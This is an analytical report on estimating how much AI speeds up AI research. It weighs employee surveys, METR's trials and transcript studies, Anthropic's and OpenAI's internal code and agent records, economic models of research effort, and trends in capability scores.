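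Anthropic wrote that it took the 4x figure seriously and that the figure matched its experience of the model. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* raises the question of what "productivity uplift" means. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost its AI systems and every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour, without getting tired. That would be an enormous gain. An employee who meant only that AI wrote code four times faster would be making a much smaller claim.

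Anthropic follows the survey results in the system card with examples of where the model falls short of the company's research scientists and engineers. It also judged that the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Cunningham and colleagues call the 4x figure "very likely to be an overestimate". Individual answers can also differ widely. In an earlier and much smaller Anthropic survey, 16 employees estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had made them between 30 and 700 per cent more productive, with a mean of 152 per cent.

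The lowest of the self-reported figures comes from late 2024, when the AI 2027 forecasters polled four researchers at leading AI companies. They asked how much AI assistance was currently multiplying algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI systems from after 2022. The median answer was about 1.15. In a longer list of answers collected up to March 2025, one answer was 2 and the others ranged from about 1.05 to 1.3.

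This question is the closest to the progress multiplier, but four people are too few for a reliable median. One of the forecasters suspected even 1.15 was too high. At least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work by researchers with faster progress overall, and the forecaster thought researchers tend to underestimate how much smaller the speedup in overall progress is.

### Why the figures differ

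| Source | Period | Quantity | Uplift or multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of four researchers | late 2024 | Company-wide algorithmic progress | about 1.15 |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Measured time on tasks chosen in advance | 0.84 |
| METR follow-up | from August 2025 | Measured time on tasks chosen in advance | 1.04 (new developers), 1.22 (returning developers) |
| METR survey | February to April 2026 | Reported value of a person's work | 1.4 to 2 |
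| METR survey | February to April 2026 | Reported speed on tasks | 3 |
| Anthropic poll | early 2026 | Reported productivity, undefined | about 4 |

The models improved a lot over this period, so part of the increase down the table is probably real. But the figures also measure different things. The figure for speed on tasks would be higher than the figure for company-wide progress even if everyone used the same model and judged its effects perfectly.

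AI changes which tasks people do as well as how fast they do them. METR gives the example of an academic who starts using AI to build a small website. Suppose she spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9. But she would never have built the website by hand. If it's worth as much to her as 6 hours of ordinary work, her week now produces 42 hours' worth of value instead of 40, an uplift of 1.05.

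A survey question about speed therefore needs to specify whether it means the tasks people would have done without AI or the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI made them quicker. METR suspects that respondents in Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would raise their estimates.

The same difficulty affects estimates that do not rely on memory. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each accepted change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the changes a contributor completed in a day totalled more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8 per cent of contributor-days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

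METR emphasised value because it is closer to a person's contribution to AI progress. But even an accurate answer about value covers only one person's work, and a speed-up on some tasks has to be reduced in several steps to estimate the gain in research effort.

A researcher might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 24 on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes her coding four times faster, she finishes the week's work in 28 hours, an uplift of 1.43 by Amdahl's law. All her colleagues might gain as much while the laboratory gets no more chips for experiments. The formula used earlier gives labour and experimental compute an exponent of 0.5 each, so research effort would rise by a factor of 1.43 to the power 0.5, or 1.20. If doubling effort makes new improvements arrive only 1.41 times as fast, the progress multiplier is 1.09.

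In this example, a fourfold speed-up in coding raises research effort by 20 per cent and the pace of progress by 9 per cent. The shares and exponents are invented, but each reduction has a real cause. Under Redwood Research's stricter reading, all of the staff's labour counts four times over, and the same formulas would double research effort and make progress 1.41 times as fast. The 4x figure alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

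Most of the errors discussed so far make survey estimates too high, but individual uplift can also understate the total gain. METR points out that it leaves out research that AI systems do on their own and any changes in how a company organises its work. For example, a laboratory that lets agents run experiments overnight could get more research done even if no employee became faster.

METR recommends that AI companies ask their staff about value rather than speed, and carefully define what they are measuring. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than employees do. As another check, METR could survey the same people again later and compare the uplift they had expected with the uplift they report.

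### Uplift as a trend

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using growth in uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is its term for an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but it was unclear what horizon such a system would have.

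The simplest version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, so a system that doesn't help at all counts as zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts coding uplift at 2 today, assumes that the gain doubles every five months, and expects the Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

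Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement based on conflicting evidence. He treats the figure of 1.04 from METR's follow-up trial as something like a lower bound, and also considers Anthropic's figure of 4 and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 for all labour in AI research. The milestone would be about 33 months away if uplift today were only 1.2, and about 13 months away if it were 4.

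The growth rate is based mostly on two Anthropic surveys. In September 2025, some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported a median uplift of 1.25 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4. The gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months, because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

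The forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this would distort the trend only if they exaggerated more over time. That holds if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, since halving both reported gains, 0.25 and 3, leaves the doubling time unchanged, but not if they exaggerate their total output. If the true uplift was 20 per cent below the reported figure in both surveys, it rose from 1.0 to 3.2, so the gain started at zero and has no doubling time. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the forecasters compare a median from one with a geometric mean from the other.

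METR's survey of technical workers avoids some of these problems because it asked the same people the same question about several dates. Their median answers imply that the gain rose from 0.3 in March 2025 to 1 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months. They expect it to reach only 1.5 a year later, which would mean a doubling time of about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's five-month doubling time would bring it above 5 by then. Since people seem to misjudge even the present gain, their forecasts are a poor reason to expect a slowdown, but repeating the survey in 2027 would show whether they or the AI Futures Project came closer.

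These trends give a rough estimate of the productivity gain per ECI point. The AI Futures Project assumes that the ECI currently rises by 15 points a year. METR's medians of 1.3 and 2 are a year apart, so each point added about 3 per cent to the value that respondents said they produced. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the gain over working without AI doubles every 6.25 points, so each point increases that gain by about 12 per cent. At an uplift of 1.2, most of the coding output would exist without AI, so an extra point raises total output by only 2 per cent. The increase is about 6 per cent at an uplift of 2 and about 9 per cent at 4.

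On this trend, each capability point becomes more valuable as uplift rises, although it never adds more than about 12 per cent. This would strengthen the feedback loop over time. However, the figures are for coding, and the gain in research effort would be smaller for the reasons given above. They are also based on all growth in uplift, some of which surely came from people learning to use AI and from better software around the models, rather than from better models.

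### The missing experiment

Comparing work with AI to work without it measures how much AI helps, but the feedback loop depends on how much that help grows as models become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for a randomized trial of the benefits of extra capability. In such a trial, a laboratory could give some researchers a stronger model and others a weaker one, and compare how much research each group completes.

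Everyone in this trial would have a fairly good AI system, so fewer people should refuse to take part or hold back their most tedious tasks. The laboratory might also be able to hide which model each person was using, so that expectations affected the results less. Neither is possible when one group has to work without AI. Because both groups would use similar software and have similar experience with AI, the comparison would separate the effect of the model from the effect of learning to use it.

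An experiment comparing two models needs a capability gap large enough to produce a detectable difference in people's speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7. If that point made people 9 per cent faster, and task times varied as much as in METR's 2025 trial, the experiment would need about 1,600 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With models five points apart and the same gain per point, about 65 tasks would be enough. If each point added only 2 per cent, even a five-point gap would require about 1,200 tasks. A larger gap reduces the number of tasks needed, but it gives an average over the whole range and could hide a recent rise in the productivity gain per point.

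Timing individual tasks would also bring back the problem of the academic's website. To measure research effort, a laboratory could assign the models to whole teams for several weeks and let the teams choose their own work. Experts who did not know which model each team had used could then judge the value of the results. The teams would need equal experimental compute, so that the effect of a better model was not confused with that of more chips. They would also have to keep their improvements to themselves until the end, because a useful tool built with the stronger model could speed up the teams using the weaker one.

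A laboratory that is reluctant to deny its best model to half of its researchers could instead give a new model to some teams earlier than others. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If Anthropic had randomly chosen which teams got the model in February and which in April, it could have compared them over those six weeks.

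## What AI companies' internal records show

AI companies already record how much code their engineers produce, how long their agents run and how much compute those agents use. Unlike survey answers, these records don't rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But they measure activity, and converting it into research effort requires assumptions about what it is worth.

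### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

This share shows who writes the code, but not how much work gets done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, she merges as much as before. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, its engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Even well-written code can be worth little, for example if it belongs to a tool that someone uses once. So a reader's objection that engineers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they merge is fair about bugs, but doesn't show that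 the code is valuable.

Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 8 times the old level, though Anthropic gives the comparison period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) puts the multiple at 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026. These are averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the median contributor's increase may differ.

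The two statistics are only roughly consistent. If Claude writes 80 per cent of eight times as much code, people still write 1.6 times as much as they did before they had Claude. Their output would be unchanged only if Claude's share were 87.5 per cent. "More than 80 per cent" could mean 87.5 per cent, but the two statistics may also count different code.

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and one of its examples shows why. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among the jobs that people would not otherwise have done, so it did not save four years of human work.

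More code also takes more checking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now also reviews every proposed code change. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index, which relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. If Claude had taken over 26 per cent of the staff's former work and needed no supervision, staff could have moved to the remaining 74 per cent, raising output by a factor of at most 1.35. Time spent on supervision lowers this figure. The index could also rise because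 Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started. The gain would then depend on the value of those projects.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning running models to write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but OpenAI does not give its level. It could have gone from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have very different implications for the feedback loop.

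OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own. It also tests its models on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving training methods, and combines the results into an index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7, a result OpenAI describes as "accelerating internal research across the board". But as with other benchmark averages, the 16-point difference does not correspond to any particular amount of research.

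OpenAI gave a fuller account in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Before June, they ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

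An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so the 3.1 agent-days do not mean that OpenAI's research staff has in effect quadrupled. An agent may finish a day's programming in ten minutes, or spend all night on an approach that a person would have abandoned. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too.

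Technical support provides better evidence of saved labour. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. In this case, an AI system replaced work that people were already doing, although OpenAI does not report how many hours it saved.

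OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning still made up very little of the output. Planning's small share matters because the tasks that AI does not help with limit the total gain more and more.

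Based on these measurements, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which includes human direction. But an intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging, so the rate doesn't show how much time the system saves.

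In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra for security reasons. Its records show that the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in a set of training workloads fell by 59 per cent in a week, and that work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting. If so, agents that propose still more experiments will add less than they would at a company with spare chips.

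### What eight times more code implies

Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's line count is more informative than it looks. He wants to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. He assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and, to begin with, that a new line of code is as good as an old one. His simplest model is

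*U = M^β*

where U is researcher uplift, M is the multiple by which code output has risen, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is 2.83. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa chose because most people he asked found about half reasonable. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, uplift would be exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, it would be 1.7.

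An uplift of 2.83 is possible even though Amdahl's law caps the gain at 2 when AI speeds up only half of the work. The law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Under that assumption, code output could not have more than doubled either, but it rose eightfold, so researchers must be using more code for each hour of other work. If they divide their time sensibly, the extra code is worth having.

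How far code can make up for other work is uncertain, so Kwa tries a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low σ means that code is of little use without more thinking, writing and discussion to go with it. A high σ means that researchers can replace much of that other work with more code. With g for the speed-up in each hour of coding, the more general model is

*U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))*

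*M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)*

Kwa knows M, picks a value of σ, and solves for g and U.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

In the top row, coding is so fast that researchers produce eight times as much code in 17 per cent of their time and use the saved hours to do 1.66 times as much other work. At an elasticity of 2, coding has sped up much less, and researchers spend most of their day producing the same amount of code. Their other work falls to about a third of its old level, but the additional code makes up for this. Uplift is almost the same in both cases.

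This stability is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect on uplift when M is close to e² (about 7.39), and Anthropic's figure is 8. The choice of σ matters more for other multiples.

The weakest assumption is that all lines are equally valuable. Kwa first adjusts for AI probably helping more with low-stakes code, which reduces uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. He then adjusts for wordiness, since ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold code output by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and he has heard that newer models are not much wordier.

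Some of the code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His model accounts for some of this by making each additional line worth less than the last. But it assumes that researchers stop when more code is no longer worth their time. They may continue if writing code with an agent is more fun than thinking about an experiment. Developers in METR's trial kept using AI when it slowed them down.

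Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one statistic. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Real code output would then have risen by a factor of 2.7, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. With this smaller increase in output, uplift falls from 1.8 to 1.5 as σ rises from 0.5 to 2, so it stays below 2 throughout that range. These two modest corrections are enough to overturn the claim in Kwa's title, although they still leave a substantial gain. However, Kwa's assumption that AI gives no help outside coding is probably too pessimistic. If AI made the other work 1.3 times faster, his figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

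Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate the gain in research speed, because research also depends on compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress may be proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a lower figure in February 2026. Redwood Research quotes him as saying that coding models gave "maybe" a 15 to 20 per cent total speed-up, compared with perhaps 5 per cent six months before. Anthropic's code output in the preceding quarter was 2.5 times the old level. Kwa's simple formula, with Greenblatt's exponents, converts that increase into a speed-up of 29 per cent. Amodei was guessing and did not define the speed-up precisely, but his figure suggests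 that the formulas may overestimate it.

Evidence from other software supports the same conclusion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.67 when activity reaches 2.8 times its old level, but releases reached only 1.3 times theirs. If output at Anthropic responded as weakly to code, eight times more code would mean an uplift of about 1.7. The comparison is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and a release is not a research result. Releases may also contain more than they used to, although one might then have expected more downloads.

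### Estimates from agent transcripts

Transcripts of coding-agent sessions show what the agents did, unlike counts of lines of code. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026. To estimate the time saved, she divided the time an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI by the time the staff spent.

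Deng used one model to summarise each transcript and another, GPT-5, to estimate how many hours a person would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. She told GPT-5 to ignore failed tasks, abandoned plans and the work of setting up agents. To measure the time spent with AI, she divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. She counted each window once, even if two agents were running side by side. This method misses time people spend reading an agent's code without typing, but it also counts a full ten minutes for a single short message.

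The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on productivity gains. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own, but they were higher in most of the 34 cases METR checked. METR's staff also know their own projects better than the generic engineer in the comparison does, so they would have needed less time without AI than that engineer.

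Excluding work that people would not have done without AI reduces productivity estimates the most. METR examined eight code changes from one staff member and found that the changes this person would have skipped without AI made up about 47 per cent of the estimated human time. Suppose a researcher uses Claude for four hours a day and completes work that would take 40 hours by hand, a tenfold saving. If she would have skipped 47 per cent of this work without AI, and that part is worth nothing, she has done 21 hours' worth of useful work in four hours, or 5.3 times as much as by hand. If she spends the other four hours of her day in meetings, her total is 25 hours' worth in eight, an uplift of 3.2. The work she would have skipped is probably worth something, so this figure probably understates Claude's effect, but any error in the tenfold estimate carries over.

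The person with the highest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials assigned developers one task at a time, so they may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. Those gains are also the most doubtful, because people may give their extra agents the least important tasks. A sample of seven people is too small to show which effect is larger.

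METR suggests that AI developers run the same analysis on their own transcripts. A company could check the estimates by asking researchers, before they start a task, whether they would do it without AI.

### What spending reveals

Cunningham and colleagues propose using a company's budget to estimate how much a better model would add to research effort, without measuring anyone's productivity.

Consider a laboratory that spends 10 per cent of its research budget on AI inference and the rest on people and experiments. If another dollar of inference added more to research than another dollar of experiments, the laboratory should move money to inference until the two were equal. Once it has done so for all its inputs, a 1 per cent larger budget buys 1 per cent more research effort, however the laboratory spends the additional money. Running 1 per cent more copies of its AI costs 0.1 per cent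 of the budget, so it raises research effort by 0.1 per cent. The elasticity of research effort to inference therefore equals inference's share of spending. (This assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort, which is a matter of how one defines the index of effort.)

A better model enters the calculation as if it were more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues write the amount of AI labour as

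*AI labour = K × C^γ*

where K is the quantity of inference compute, C is capability, and γ (gamma) shows how well capability substitutes for copies. Research effort then responds to capability by

*d ln R / d ln C = γ × S*

where S is the share of research spending that goes to AI inference. Since C is again e raised to the power of the ECI, γ × S is also roughly the fractional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute. The shares below are assumptions.

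| Share of research spending on AI inference | Gain per ECI point, γ = 0.15 | Gain per ECI point, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.015 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.15 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 3.75 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 15 per cent |

If inference's share of OpenAI's research spending rose as fast as its share of research compute, the gain per point rose 100-fold in six months. But that could mean a move from the first row to the third, or from far below the first row to the second. To reach a gain of 9 per cent a point, the higher figure in the earlier examples, a laboratory would have to spend 30 to 60 per cent of its research budget on inference.

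OpenAI's figures for daily use allow a rough guess at inference's share of research spending. If half of its researchers use at least $600 of tokens a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940. Suppose a researcher also costs $2,000 a day and uses $4,000 of experimental compute. Inference would then be about 14 per cent of spending, and each ECI point would add 2 to 4 per cent to research effort. The $2,000 and $4,000 are invented, and the tokens may cost OpenAI less than it charges customers, so this calculation only illustrates how little additional data the method needs.

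The method assumes that companies spend efficiently, which is hard to believe when the share spent on coding agents has just grown 100-fold. Either the agents' value rose enormously within six months or OpenAI had been using too few of them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even an inefficient company's budget shows what it believes each input is worth. That belief is useful evidence because the company knows more about its research than outsiders do, but its managers may misjudge AI's value just as developers do. The estimate of γ is also uncertain because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

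More seriously, the cost-share method can undervalue a better model that does things no number of copies of the old one could do. In the apple-picking model, a laboratory soon runs out of improvements that its present agents can find, so it would spend little on running those agents. The method would then give a low estimate of the response to capability, even though an agent that could find improvements the present agents can't might be worth a great deal. The method is therefore more trustworthy for small improvements in models than for those that open up new kinds of work.

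### What companies could publish

Companies could get most of the missing figures from their accounts. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and consider three relatively straightforward for companies to collect: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute between uses, and the capital share, which is the fraction of research spending that goes on capital such as chips instead of labour. Recording how researchers divide their time would take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the data that would fill the gaps in their growth model.

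| Data | Who proposes it | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on inference for research, by field and over time | Cunningham and colleagues | Response of research effort to capability, by the cost-share method |
| Number of researchers, separate from engineers and other staff | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Growth of research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of research effort |
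| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Researchers' division of time between tasks | Chan and colleagues | How far code replaces other work |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Cunningham and colleagues | AI's direct contribution to research |

The data on researchers' time would test Kwa's argument directly. In his model, researchers who now spend 17 per cent of their time coding must be coding 23 times faster, while those who spend 83 per cent must be coding about five times faster. Anthropic could use time-tracking software to find out which is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop such software.

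The share of technical advances that AI produced would come closest to measuring research itself, but would be the hardest to define. A company would have to decide how to credit an improvement that a person proposed and an agent implemented, and how to weigh a new training method against a slightly faster piece of code. Weighting each advance by the compute it saves would work for many advances, but not for those that give models new abilities.

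Companies may not want competitors to know their spending or the size of their training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. These totals would help to estimate how fast research effort is growing, but would hide how much laboratories differ in their reliance on AI. OpenAI has gone further and called for a law requiring AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It has already published the growth of its coding-inference share, so the most useful next step would be to publish the share itself.

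## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI makes research much more productive, models should improve faster than they used to. Surveys and company records measure the work that goes into AI research, while capability scores measure its results. But AI's help is only one of many reasons those scores rise.

### The capability trend since 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The earlier rate is less reliable because ECI estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizon has also grown faster, by about 40 per cent, since October 2024.

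The pace has hardly changed since the break. In Epoch AI's data, the record score was 136.6 in September 2024 (o1-mini), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). It rose about 15 points a year in both periods, and Epoch AI's fitted line rises 14 points a year.

Rates over shorter periods can be misleading. The record climbed at 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026, then at 6 points a year until June. Neither rate is reliable, because the 90 per cent confidence interval for a single model is about six points wide. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered the quick succession of Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos, and thought that an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell.

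Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the data do not establish the exact shape.

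The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

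AI's help with research probably did not cause the break in 2024. The four researchers whom the AI 2027 forecasters polled late that year thought AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.15, and developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI in early 2025. The trend doesn't suggest a self-sustaining loop either. Such a loop would make the ECI climb more steeply every year even with a fixed number of people and chips, but the record score has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024 even though companies kept adding both.

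### How a steady trend can hide AI's help

A straight line does not show that AI contributes nothing. METR (2026) notes that finding AI's share of the progress also requires estimating other contributions. Laboratories have hired more researchers and bought more chips, so progress could have sped up without AI's help. It could also have stayed steady because AI's help made up for slower growth in another input.

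Faster research also takes time to show up in the ECI, because it can't affect the index until a company releases a model that benefits from it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally in February 2026, so only models released some months later can reflect its help. Even then, the effect would be hard to see at first. On the slopes used earlier, algorithms whose efficiency triples every year add about 7 points a year to the ECI. If AI doubled that growth rate, the index would be only 3.5 points above its old trend after six months, which is about the margin of error for one model.

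The most important reason is that AI's help may only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ and β in the Jones model are both 1, the growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, research effort must also triple every year to keep up that pace. If growth in staff and compute only doubles research effort each year, the remaining factor of 1.5 has to come from AI.

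| Year | Algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed | Effort from people and compute alone | AI research productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |

By the third year, AI multiplies research effort by 3.4, but efficiency grows no faster than it did at the start, so someone looking only at the trend line would see no effect. Yet if the laboratory lost its AI systems, its progress would immediately slow to 30 per cent of its present pace.

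This argument explains how a steady trend can hide a large benefit from AI, but a steady trend still isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. In the example, progress only holds its pace even though staff and compute keep growing. The earlier formula for steady growth gives a loop strength of 1 − ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.37, so progress would slow if staff and compute were fixed.

There is some evidence that the offset is real. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms that suggest improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. But METR estimates that a 1 per cent gain in the NanoGPT speedrun cost about the same throughout, which is evidence against this, although the estimate covers only a narrow range.

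The argument's weakness is that it fits any amount of help from AI, provided that ideas become harder to find at just the right rate. It also requires a coincidence. The ECI was already rising steadily in 2025, when AI probably helped researchers much less than it does now. If staff and compute were enough to sustain that pace, more help from AI should have bent the line upwards, unless growth in the other inputs slowed or ideas became harder to find more quickly. The steady trend up to June 2026 is therefore modest evidence that AI had not greatly sped up research by late 2025. Because of the delay, it provides little evidence about the effect of models released in 2026.

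### Anthropic's search for acceleration caused by AI

AI companies can separate these causes better than outsiders because they know their own inputs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They recommend that companies monitor this acceleration internally, since inferences from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

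Anthropic has a formal reason to check whether AI progress has sped up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D". Neither condition refers to a benchmark score. The second defines the dangerous capability by its effect on the pace of research, so Anthropic has to work out what caused any acceleration it finds.

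In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. To find out why, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant aid from the AI models available at the time, but did not publish details. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether an AI system came up with an important idea, but they are less suited to detecting small time savings spread over thousands of tasks, such as experiments that started a day earlier because an agent had written the code.

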